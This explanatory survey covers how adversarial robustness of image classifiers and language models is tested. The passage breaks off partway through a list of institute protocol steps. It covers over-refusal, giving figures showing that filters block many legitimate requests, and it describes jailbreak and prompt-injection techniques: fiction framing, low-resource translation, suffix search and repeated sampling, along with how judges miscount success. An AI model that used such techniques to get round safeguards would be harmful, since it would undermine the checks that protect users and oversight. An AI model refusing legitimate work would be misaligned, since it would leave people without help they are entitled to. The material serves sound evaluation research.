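One classifier of handwritten digits kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a mathematical proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack could have missed failures on at most 0.64% of the pictures. Most classifiers have no such proof to check against. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

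### A public ranking and its entry rules

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, used AutoAttack to build a public ranking of image classifiers. They run the test themselves instead of relying on designers' results. They also exclude three kinds of classifier:

- those whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, like the classifier that rounds its score in the earlier example
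- those that answer partly at random
- those that run an optimisation procedure each time they classify a picture

Defences of these kinds often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Croce and colleagues preferred a reliable ranking to one open to every defence. The entry rules make the standard search workable, but a developer whose defence breaks those rules gets no result, even if the defence is good.

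The ranking also accepts adaptive attacks. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed classifier, and the ranking shows the lowest accuracy any attack has reached. AutoAttack gives a warning when its black-box attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks, which is one of the signs of a weak attack described earlier. Classifier B in the table triggers this warning. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it from 30 random starting points instead of one, its accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

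RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). It lists only defended classifiers, so readers can't see how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* adds a comparison with undefended classifiers and finds that recent robust classifiers have narrowed the gap, but it remains substantial.

### Where the standard search fails

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a defence that the entry rules would exclude, but its designers relied on AutoAttack to test it. The defence makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, classifies them using several layers of the network, and combines the results with an unusual voting rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on a sample of 100 small photographs.

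They then built an adaptive attack from known techniques. A basic search with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0%. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when they attacked a copy of the classifier that used a plain average instead of the voting rule, then transferred the results to the real one. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered accuracy to 27.5%, and using more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

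Other evidence had seemed to support the defence. When an attacker searched for changes that would make the classifier label a picture as a cat, the changes looked like a cat to people too, which is common with robust classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found that this can also happen with a weak one. A better check was to retrain the classifier's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then run the designers' original attack. The attack found only 60% of these planted examples, so it was too weak to measure the defence.

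In the first version of the adaptive attack, each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. One of the defence's designers found the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but the episode illustrates a drawback of tailor-made attacks, which is that nobody else has used or checked them before.

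*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises different objections. A simple detector easily recognised the changes AutoAttack made, and the attack became less effective as image resolution rose. The detector result matters for deployed systems, where an attack has to get past every layer of defence. But it doesn't show that the detector would stop an attacker who knew about it, and adaptive attacks have defeated similar detectors.

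### Which attack program to use

Widely used programs have mistakes too. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 versions of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, counting each gradient calculation as a query. This limit is fairer than giving each attack the same number of steps, because one step can take several queries.

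The team then ranked the attacks by how close each came to the best known result. For every attack, they plotted how a classifier's accuracy falls as the allowed change grows, and they drew a further curve from the most successful attack on each picture. An attack's score is

(B − A) / (B − A*)

where A is the area under its own curve and A* is the area under the best curve. B is the classifier's ordinary accuracy multiplied by the size of change at which the best attacks fool it on every picture. Suppose ordinary accuracy is 90% and the best attacks fool the classifier every time at ten brightness steps, so that B is 9. If A* is 3 and A is 4.5, the score is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%.

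Under the pixel rule, a version of AutoAttack's APGD scored highest on small photographs, at 97.6%. No attack reached 100% overall, which supports combining several. The score only compares attacks with one another, though, so a weakness that all 102 versions missed would not lower any attack's score.

The same attack could score very differently depending on who programmed it. Under a limit on the total change to a picture, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in ART, a public library of attacks. The ART version restarted its search five times by default and ran out of queries. More queries might have narrowed the gap, but the gap would still mislead a tester who assumed the two programs were interchangeable. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that robustness guarantees may be invalid if the attacks behind them were flawed. A standard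 therefore needs to specify the exact program and its settings, not just the attack's name.

### Attacks of an unforeseen kind

AutoAttack adapts its search to each classifier but keeps to one rule about what may change. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) introduced a measure for attackers who don't keep to the rule that the designers had in mind. The tester chooses kinds of change that the classifier didn't meet in training, such as warping a picture or adding artificial fog in the most damaging way. The tester applies them at many strengths, up to the point where people can no longer recognise the picture, and compares the classifier with one trained against that very attack:

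score = 100 × average accuracy of the classifier / average accuracy of the specially trained one

If the two averages are 30% and 60%, the score is 50. A score near 100 means the classifier does about as well as one whose designers knew the attack in advance.

OpenAI found that training a model against one kind of change often didn't help against others and could even make the model less robust to them. In one example, training against small changes to every pixel also improved robustness to changes with a limited total size, but that robustness fell again as the training changes became larger.

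Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test suite of unforeseen attacks and found that the defences of the time offered little protection against them. The suite widens the range of attacks a standard can cover, but publishing it lets designers train against those attacks. A tester who wants to measure robustness to unforeseen attacks has to keep inventing new ones or keep some unpublished.

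The same applies to any published search program, since a designer can keep adjusting a defence until the program fails. Otherwise, this way of standardising has few drawbacks. Anyone with the classifier can repeat the test, and results are comparable across all classifiers that meet the entry rules, although the tester needs access to the model's internals.

### Keeping the inputs private and renewing them

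Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) withhold the attack prompts used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, and the code that generates them, so that developers can't train models on them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for the plain requests to 18.7% for the rewritten ones. The higher figure is an average over attacks chosen in advance, so it isn't an estimate of the worst case.

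Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the form of the jailbreak and refused regardless of the request. They may also have failed to understand the altered requests, or the automated judges may have made mistakes. If the first explanation is right, keeping the prompts secret gave limited protection, because the techniques behind them were already public.

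Keeping the test prompts secret makes results harder to check. MLCommons lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence, but other readers have to trust the result. Secrecy also weakens with use, because testing a closed model means sending the prompts to its developer's computers, where the developer could record them and use them in training. If a model is downloadable, a tester can avoid this by running it on private machines.

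One compromise is to publish part of the test. MLCommons does this with AILuminate, a related benchmark that tests models without jailbreaks. It has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the practice set has probably been fitted to it.

Renewing a test's inputs limits the damage if they leak. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a benchmark that researchers can rebuild as new models and attacks appear. They generate many attacks on a group of development models and select effective ones for the test. They then tried the benchmark on 13 models that they had not used to build it. On ten of these, the attacks succeeded more often than they did on average across the development models. Attacks selected on several models can therefore work widely, which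 is a partial exception to the claim that models need different inputs, though they may not be the worst inputs for any one of those models.

Renewing the test means that results from different editions aren't directly comparable. Suppose attacks succeed on model X 20% of the time in the spring edition and on model Y 30% of the time in the autumn edition. Y's higher rate may only reflect stronger attacks in the autumn edition. A tester can check this by running the autumn edition on X. If those attacks succeed 35% of the time, Y is the better of the two. This check requires access to the old model in its original form, which the developer of a closed model may no longer provide.

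### Giving every attacker the same budget

Some safes are rated by how long they withstand a skilled person with a given set of tools. The person can choose where to drill. A test of an AI model could likewise standardise the attacker's effort and leave the method open.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox that makes tests of language models easier to compare. Text has no natural limit like the one on pixel changes in image tests, so the toolbox records the number of queries, the time taken and the computation used. It counts the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it until the model gives a harmful answer.

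Which of two attacks takes fewer queries can depend on how many harmful answers the attacker wants. Suppose one attack uses 1,000 queries to find a message that then works half the time, while another needs no preparation but works only once in 500 tries. A single harmful answer takes about 1,002 queries with the first attack and about 500 with the second. Ten answers take about 1,020 with the first and about 5,000 with the second.

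The attacker's budget can also change which model ranks as more robust. An attacker with 100 queries might break model X on 10% of requests and model Y on 20%, while one with 10,000 queries might break X on 80% and Y on 30%. Reporting success rates at several budgets is therefore more informative than reporting the rate at one. The toolbox can provide the data for this because it can evaluate an attack after every step of its search.

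This approach lets testers adapt to each model and still report results in the same units. But an expert can do far more with 1,000 queries than a beginner, and none of the three measures counts human work. That omission is serious because people did better as a group than an automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest. Results are also hard to reproduce, because another team will have different ideas, and the same team can't forget what it learned the first time. Using several teams and varying the order in which they attack the models would reduce these problems but make the test more expensive.

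### Why language models have no AutoAttack

Limbach and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich wrote in June 2026 that AutoAttack had largely solved the problem of reliable testing for image classifiers, but that language models still had no equivalent. The claim about image classifiers is somewhat generous, given the failures described above. They set out six criteria that an equivalent test attack would have to meet.

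| Criterion | What the attack should do |
|---|---|
| Access | Work without seeing the model's internals |
| Transferability | Remain effective on other models and other harmful requests |
| Adaptability | Adjust itself using the target's responses |
| Applicability | Need little manual work and few queries to the target |
| Efficiency | Cost little in computing and fees |
| Harmfulness | Draw out seriously harmful answers, and keep improving as it gets more computation |

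Limbach and colleagues found that existing attacks meet only some of their criteria. Gradient attacks need the model's weights, which rules out most leading systems, and they can't follow a gradient through a filter that only allows or blocks a message. People can design strong attacks against a particular defence, but repeating this for the next one takes a lot of work. The team drew up the criteria while designing an attack to meet them, so another team might have set different priorities.

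Not all of the criteria matter equally for measuring the worst case. An attack doesn't have to transfer if the tester can run it directly on the model, and making few queries is less important when the provider has exempted the tester from bans. Black-box access makes a test more widely usable, but a developer who uses only black-box attacks gives up information that could reveal further weaknesses. Requiring little manual work also conflicts with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that people must design adaptive attacks for each defence. Limbach and colleagues settle for an attack that adjusts itself automatically.

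Entry rules like those that made RobustBench reliable would exclude most deployed chatbots, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and their filters often give an attacker no gradient to follow. A standard test of chatbots would have to allow both features, even though they make standard attacks on image classifiers unreliable.

Scoring is also harder, because somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Limbach and colleagues found that automated judges could overstate attack success by up to 213% compared with human judges. At that extreme, a reported success rate of 31% would be about 10% if people judged the answers.

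Even the basic software is less settled than it is for images. *AdversariaLLM* documents errors that change the measured robustness of a model without any change to the model itself:

- Some attacks search directly over tokens and find sequences that no typed message can produce. The usual check looks at the attacker's text alone, but tokens at its edges can merge with the text around it. A stricter check of 750,000 candidates from 3,000 attack runs rejected 2% more of them and affected 94% of the runs.
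- Chat models expect hidden formatting that marks where each message begins and ends. Some tools use a different format from the developer's, and some formats insert the current date, so the same test can give different results on different days.
- To save time, testers often have a model answer several messages at once. With standard software, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token answer as it did to a single message only 19% of the time. The toolbox raised this to 71%.

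Correcting such token-handling errors raised one attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models, although the attack, the model and the requests were the same. Testers can also create a mismatch by changing a model's standing instructions. Under the instructions used in its training, a model may reliably refuse harmful requests but also refuse many harmless ones, and it may refuse fewer of both under other instructions. If one tester measures attacks under the first set of instructions and another measures unnecessary refusals under the second, their combined results don't describe the model's behaviour under either set.

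### Whether to start with smaller problems

In their 2026 position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that the problems in attack research have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field moved to language models. They fear that another decade of this research may bring little meaningful progress. They also respond to four more hopeful views.

One view is that the field has become harder because it now works on real security problems instead of toy ones. Researchers could have artificially limited attacks on language models, for example to a fixed-length addition before a request, but most chose to study attackers who can write anything. Rando and colleagues agree that showing a real weakness can be valuable even when nobody can define "harm" precisely, but they worry that such work seldom lets researchers compare defences or measure progress.

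Others expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than errors by image classifiers, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must say "cat" for some pictures and not for others. This argument is unconvincing for broad categories of harm, since dangerous knowledge can take many forms and a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. It is stronger where the forbidden output is narrow and easy to recognise, such as one particular password.

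Some developers are content to make failures rarer by adding filters and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but it also makes rigorous testing harder, because outsiders can't adapt their attacks to defences they can't see. A developer could reduce this conflict by sharing the details with selected testers in confidence, but other researchers still couldn't repeat the tests.

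The last view is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this is probably true on average but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. FAR.AI found that the cost of jailbreaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, which suggests that safeguards can make a large practical difference even if determined attackers still get through, but the finding can't settle whether the worst case has improved.

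Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding start with narrow, formal problems, like the one the pixel rule once gave them. A standard might let the attacker add up to 20 tokens before a fixed request and define success as making the model print a particular phrase. Every tester could then run the same search and score the result without a judge. If a model failed, anyone who typed those tokens could make it print the phrase, but passing wouldn't rule out a successful attack with a longer message.

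Prompt injection may be a good place to try standardised testing, because a program can check whether an assistant sent an email that the user never asked for. Building realistic tasks takes a lot of work, though. Rando and colleagues also note that few openly available models are good enough at using tools for other researchers to repeat such tests.

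## What an attack success rate measures

Testers of language models usually summarise their results as an *attack success rate*. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this is normally the share of attack goals the attacker reached, although the name sounds like the share of attacks that worked. In a test of the homework helper, each goal might be a full solution to one exercise, and the attacker might send many messages to get it.

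A tester who tries 50 exercises wants to learn about all the exercises pupils might ask about, much as a pollster who questions a thousand voters wants to learn about the whole electorate. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the measured rate as an estimate of a probability, which depends on four things:

- the goals, meaning the whole range of requests that the tested ones represent
- the attacker's conditions, which the threat model sets out
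- the success criterion, which defines a harmful answer
- the rule for combining several attempts at the same goal

Two tests that differ in any of these may estimate different probabilities, so the gap between their rates may not reflect any difference in safety.

### One set of results, several rates

Suppose a tester tries three messages on each of four exercises.

| The message presents the exercise as | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 |
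|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scene in a play | Solved | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Part of a teacher's answer key | Refused | Solved | Solved | Refused |
| A translation task | Refused | Refused | Solved | Refused |

Four of the 12 attempts succeeded, or 33%. At least one message worked on three of the four exercises, so the rate is 75% if any success counts. The best single message, the answer key, worked on 50% of the exercises. All three messages never worked on the same exercise, so the rate is 0% if every attempt has to succeed.

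Each figure can be right for some purpose. The 75% applies to a pupil who keeps trying, and the 50% applies to one who copies the most effective message from a forum. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt at it succeeds. This measures how reliably an attack works, which would matter to an attacker who expects a ban after the first failure.

A developer who looks only at the best message can miss weaknesses. If the helper's developer blocked the answer-key message, the other two messages would still get the helper to solve exercises 1 and 3. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in two families of jailbreak, the best version of an attack also failed on some requests where other versions succeeded.

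Researchers name these rules inconsistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" sometimes means the share of goals that at least one of the messages achieved, and sometimes the success rate of the best single message.

### The best of 392 answers against one

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Their method varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as *temperature*, which makes the choice more random as it increases. The method succeeded on 89% of requests, while the suffix search by Zou and colleagues succeeded on 31%. Huang's team concluded that its method was more effective.

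Chouldechova and colleagues examined how each figure was produced. Huang's team drew eight answers with each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring program picked the most promising answer, and the judge evaluated that one. The suffix search ran for 500 steps, but the team drew only one answer, using the final suffix.

If each answer has an independent probability *p* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful answer in *K* tries is

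1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, this is 98%. A method that almost never works on a single try can therefore score close to 100%, so the gap between 89% and 31% doesn't show which method is better. A fairer comparison would have tested the suffix search with 392 attempts too, for example by trying 392 of the suffixes it produced during the search.

Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 49 answers to each request at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 answers rose steadily with temperature, so most of the apparent benefit of changing the settings came from the extra tries.

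They then sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on that model had reported success rates of 88% for the best and less than 60% for most of the others. Much of the success of elaborate jailbreaks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

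The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, and the 83% is probably too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent the same small model 50 plain requests, 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature. The classifier that Chouldechova's team had used found at least one harmful answer for 80% of the requests. A language model with more detailed instructions found one for 50%, and a person checking informally found one for about 42%. Repetition alone still drew harmful answers to a large share of the requests, but to about half as many as the classifier reported.

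Giving two attacks the same number of tries can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared a jailbreak that wraps the request in layers of fiction with one that keeps rewriting it. The fiction attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When each had up to five answers, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

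### How an average hides the spread

Two systems can have the same success rate for one attempt and very different rates for a hundred. Suppose the average chance of success per attempt is 1.4% on both. On one system, every goal has a 1.4% chance. On the other, a tenth of the goals have a 14% chance and the rest have none.

| Attempts at each goal | Equal risk on every goal | All the risk on a tenth of goals |
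|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 13% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 76% | 10% |

A tester who makes one attempt per goal can't tell these systems apart. With repeated attempts, the tester can see whether successes keep coming from the same few goals, and the developer can learn what to fix. The second system isn't necessarily safer, because the vulnerable tenth might include the most dangerous requests.

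Real systems often fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5, now an older model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had been equally vulnerable, at least one of 100 independent attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time.

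Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a way to predict the rate for many attempts from a smaller number. They make *n* attempts at every goal, count the successes on each, and fit a curve to the spread of success chances. The share of goals that survive *N* attempts is then approximately

(share that survives *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*

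where *a* comes from the fitted curve and is small when many goals have a chance close to zero. Suppose 30% of goals survive 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, about 30% × 0.1^0.4, or 12%, should survive.

A simpler method treats the observed success rate for each goal as the true probability of success. It therefore gives a goal with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of success in any later attempt, which underestimates the risk. Feng and colleagues compared both methods on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000. The simpler method was off by an average of 12.0 percentage points, and theirs by 1.7.

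They also found that an attack that is stronger than another with one attempt may be weaker with more attempts. With one attempt on GPT-4.1-mini, a program trained to write suffixes succeeded more often than an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals. By 15 attempts, the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffixes.

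The prediction only covers an attacker who keeps repeating the same attack, because switching to a different attack changes the chance of achieving each goal. It is still far more informative than the success rate for a single attempt, which is sometimes all that developers publish. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies, and only Anthropic's showed how prompt injection success grew with the number of attempts, while OpenAI's gave a single score.

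### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a tester sends 300 attack messages to the homework helper and none works. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each message independently has a probability *p* of working, the chance that all *n* messages fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which for large *n* is about

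*p* = 3/*n*

With 300 failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At 1%, a pupil who sent 100 such messages would still have a 63% chance of getting a full solution.

The calculation requires independent trials. Ten messages about each of 30 exercises aren't 300 independent trials, because messages about the same exercise tend to succeed or fail together. If the tester wants to know what share of exercises is vulnerable, the sample size is 30 and the limit is about 10%.

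The limit also applies only to messages like those the tester sent, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts. A long enough run of failed static attacks on the undefended GPT-5 Mini would have given a limit close to zero, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time.

A tester could count each complete adaptive attack as one trial. If 30 independent teams each spent a week attacking the helper and all failed, the limit would be about 10% for a team of similar skill and budget. A limit of 1% would take 300 teams, and that limit still wouldn't apply to more skilled attackers.

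### Deciding what counts as success

Some requests that published tests treat as harmful aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven might, and answering two would not. Several only asked whether the model could do something. The earlier study reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that figure is weak evidence of how often the models broke the rules.

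Testers also need to decide which answers count as successes. The simplest judge is a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and records a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues show that this check can be badly wrong. They translated harmful requests into languages that models know less well, such as Zulu and Guarani, and then translated the answers back into English. Under the phrase check, this attack had a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. When a language model with detailed instructions judged the answers, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. On one of the three models tested, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but were of no use for doing harm.

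A better criterion is how much the answer would help someone who wanted to cause harm. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, scores tests involving computer attacks. Graders consider what the user would still have to do. Someone who gets an explanation still has to write the program, while someone who gets a working program only has to choose a target. Graders score the whole conversation, because an attacker may collect a harmful program in several harmless-looking pieces.

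Such explicit criteria are uncommon in research. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left it to the program that judged the answers, with some overlap between these groups. A researcher who reuses a judging program also adopts the definition of harm built into it, which may not suit the new test.

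### Errors by the judge

Even with a clear criterion, the judge makes mistakes. When a test takes one answer per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the average rate that a tester will report as

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of attacks that the judge labels successful, and E(ASR) is its average over many repetitions of the test. α is the true probability that an attack succeeds. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels successful. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it labels successful.

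Suppose attacks really succeed half the time on both system A and system B. On A's answers, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures. On B's answers, the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each system, but the expected rates are

A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

System A looks safer by 14 percentage points only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

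False positives do the most damage when attacks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 1% and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 5% of failures, the expected rate is 5.9%, and more than four-fifths of the reported successes are mistakes. A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, as it should. The correction works only if the error rates were measured on answers like those in the test. A judge that does well on ordinary harmful answers may do much worse on the strange text that some attacks produce.

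Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's false positives on the success rate, because one mistake is enough for a goal to count as reached. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would report success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if no attack had worked. The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent.

### How well judges do under attack

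Developers of automated judges often report that their judges agree closely with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested whether this holds for answers that attacks produce. The researchers used five methods to attack four open models with 100 harmful requests. An automated judge selected answers it classified as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them on a five-point scale. The researchers then compared four other judges with the human labels.

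In the main comparison, people rated half the answers harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. One judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's answers. Changing the cutoff between harmful and harmless didn't solve the problem. Combining the judges didn't either, because they often agreed on the wrong answer.

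These figures come only from answers that one judge had already flagged and that people then labelled. This sample left out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so the figures don't mean that judges are wrong about half of all answers. They still matter because a success rate is calculated from flagged answers. The researchers therefore couldn't measure how many harmful answers the first judge had missed.

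In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack that makes random changes to letters had the highest reported success rate of all the methods, but the lowest after they corrected for false positives. Feng and colleagues found that this attack succeeded on 93% of requests after 1,000 attempts, but they also relied on automated judges, so some of those successes may be false.

One remedy is to collect several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Another is to test only on requests whose answers are easier to judge. On 41 such requests, the judges' average accuracy was 70%. But excluding the hard cases may also exclude important harms, such as subtle propaganda.

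Wan and colleagues used 520 harmful requests to attack two older Llama models and had eight automated judges score the same answers. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 answers to a suffix attack and found that the attack had succeeded on 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The attack success rates based on the judges' scores ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
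|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A paper that used the HarmBench classifier might have concluded that Llama 3 was more robust, while one that used OpenAI's filter might have concluded the opposite. The HarmBench classifier missed many cases where Llama 3 wrote fake news or fake reviews on request. OpenAI's filter flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that people hadn't labeled as successful attacks, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests for help making bombs or other weapons. The difference between the models under the HarmBench classifier could be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

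All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and their shared verdict was nearly always that the attack had failed. The other 112 answers included 39 of the 48 that people had labeled as successful attacks. This helps reconcile the two studies, because a judge can agree with people on most answers and still be unreliable on the few that determine the success rate. GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no decision came closest to the human labels. With a five-point scale, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

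Large differences were more stable. All eight judges gave a much higher success rate to an attack that removes a model's tendency to refuse than to the suffix attack, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Wan and colleagues caution that the labels come from one person, who couldn't check every factual claim. More labellers would help, but they would still need to agree on whether, for example, an obviously absurd fake news story is harmful.

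### Refusals of legitimate requests

Like a filter that blocks everything, a model that refuses everything would have the lowest attack success rate, so testers also need to report how often a system refuses legitimate requests, known as *over-refusal*. Developers can usually lower one rate by raising the other, for example by making a filter stricter.

Even a small rate of over-refusal can affect many people, because most users aren't attackers. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, the filter blocks 990 malicious ones and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 91% of the blocked requests are legitimate.

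Computer security is a hard case because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. The same network scan can help a company's staff close openings or help an attacker get in. Oathout and colleagues write requests on one topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Such requests test over-refusal better than obviously innocent ones, such as asking for a soup recipe, which almost any system will answer.

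In 2026, Anthropic reported an example of this trade-off. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests involving computer attacks much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones, which attack success rates alone would not show.

Over-refusal also depends on which part of the deployed system the tester examines, so a customer would need results for both the model and its filters. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that, in tests, Mythos rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But the company had deliberately set Fable's computer-security filters with a wide safety margin, so they blocked some harmless uses.

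If one system has a lower attack success rate but another refuses fewer legitimate requests, neither is better in every respect. A tester who can adjust the filters can set both systems to refuse the same share of legitimate requests and then compare their success rates. If the filters can't be adjusted, the choice depends on how the system will be used. More unnecessary refusals may be justified for a public chatbot that can explain dangerous biology than for a helper that might give away a maths solution.

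### What to report with a success rate

Nguyen and colleagues list the records another researcher would need to check an attack success rate. Chouldechova's and Wan's teams make overlapping recommendations. The table lists the main items, along with the need to report over-refusal.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Goals | The requests, how the tester chose them, and why answering them would be harmful |
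| System | The exact model version, its standing instructions, filters and settings |
| Attacker | Access, time, computing and human effort, and whether the attack was developed on this system or another |
| Attempts | The number per goal, the rule for stopping, the rule for combining results, and rates at several budgets |
| Baseline | The success rate of the plain requests with one attempt and with as many attempts as the attack had |
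| Success criterion | A written definition, with the judge's version, instructions and cutoff |
| Judge error | False positives and missed successes on a human-labelled sample from each system and attack |
| Independence of the judge | Whether the attack used the same judge to choose or improve its attempts |
| Uncertainty | The number of goals and the variation between complete runs of the test |
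| Over-refusal | The share of legitimate requests refused by the same system with the same settings |

The baseline shows how much the attack improves on simple repetition. The judge's independence matters because an attack refined using a judge's scores may end up fooling the judge instead of getting harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one model both to guide some attacks and to judge the results, and that they didn't repeat the complete experiment.

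The number of goals limits precision even when the tester makes many attempts at each. With 50 independently chosen goals and a measured rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Drawing 100 answers per goal measures the rate on those 50 goals more precisely, but it doesn't enlarge the sample of what attackers might ask for.

Testers should also keep every message and answer, including those from failed attempts. Another team can then apply a different judge or count only the first ten attempts without rerunning the attack, which may be impossible once the developer has replaced the model.

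## Test protocols used by developers, institutes and independent testers

After carefully measuring a model's attack success rate, a developer still has to decide whether it is low enough for release. Since early 2025, government institutes, security companies and developers have published procedures for making that decision. Most give much more detail on how to test than on what result should stop a release.

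### Five steps from the UK institute

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers whose models could help people cause harm:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must withstand.
2. List the safeguards. Some limit what a user can get from the system, some keep attackers from reaching it at all, and some keep the others working over time.
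3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red teaming, static tests and automated attacks. Outsiders should produce or review some of it.
4. Plan when to test again.
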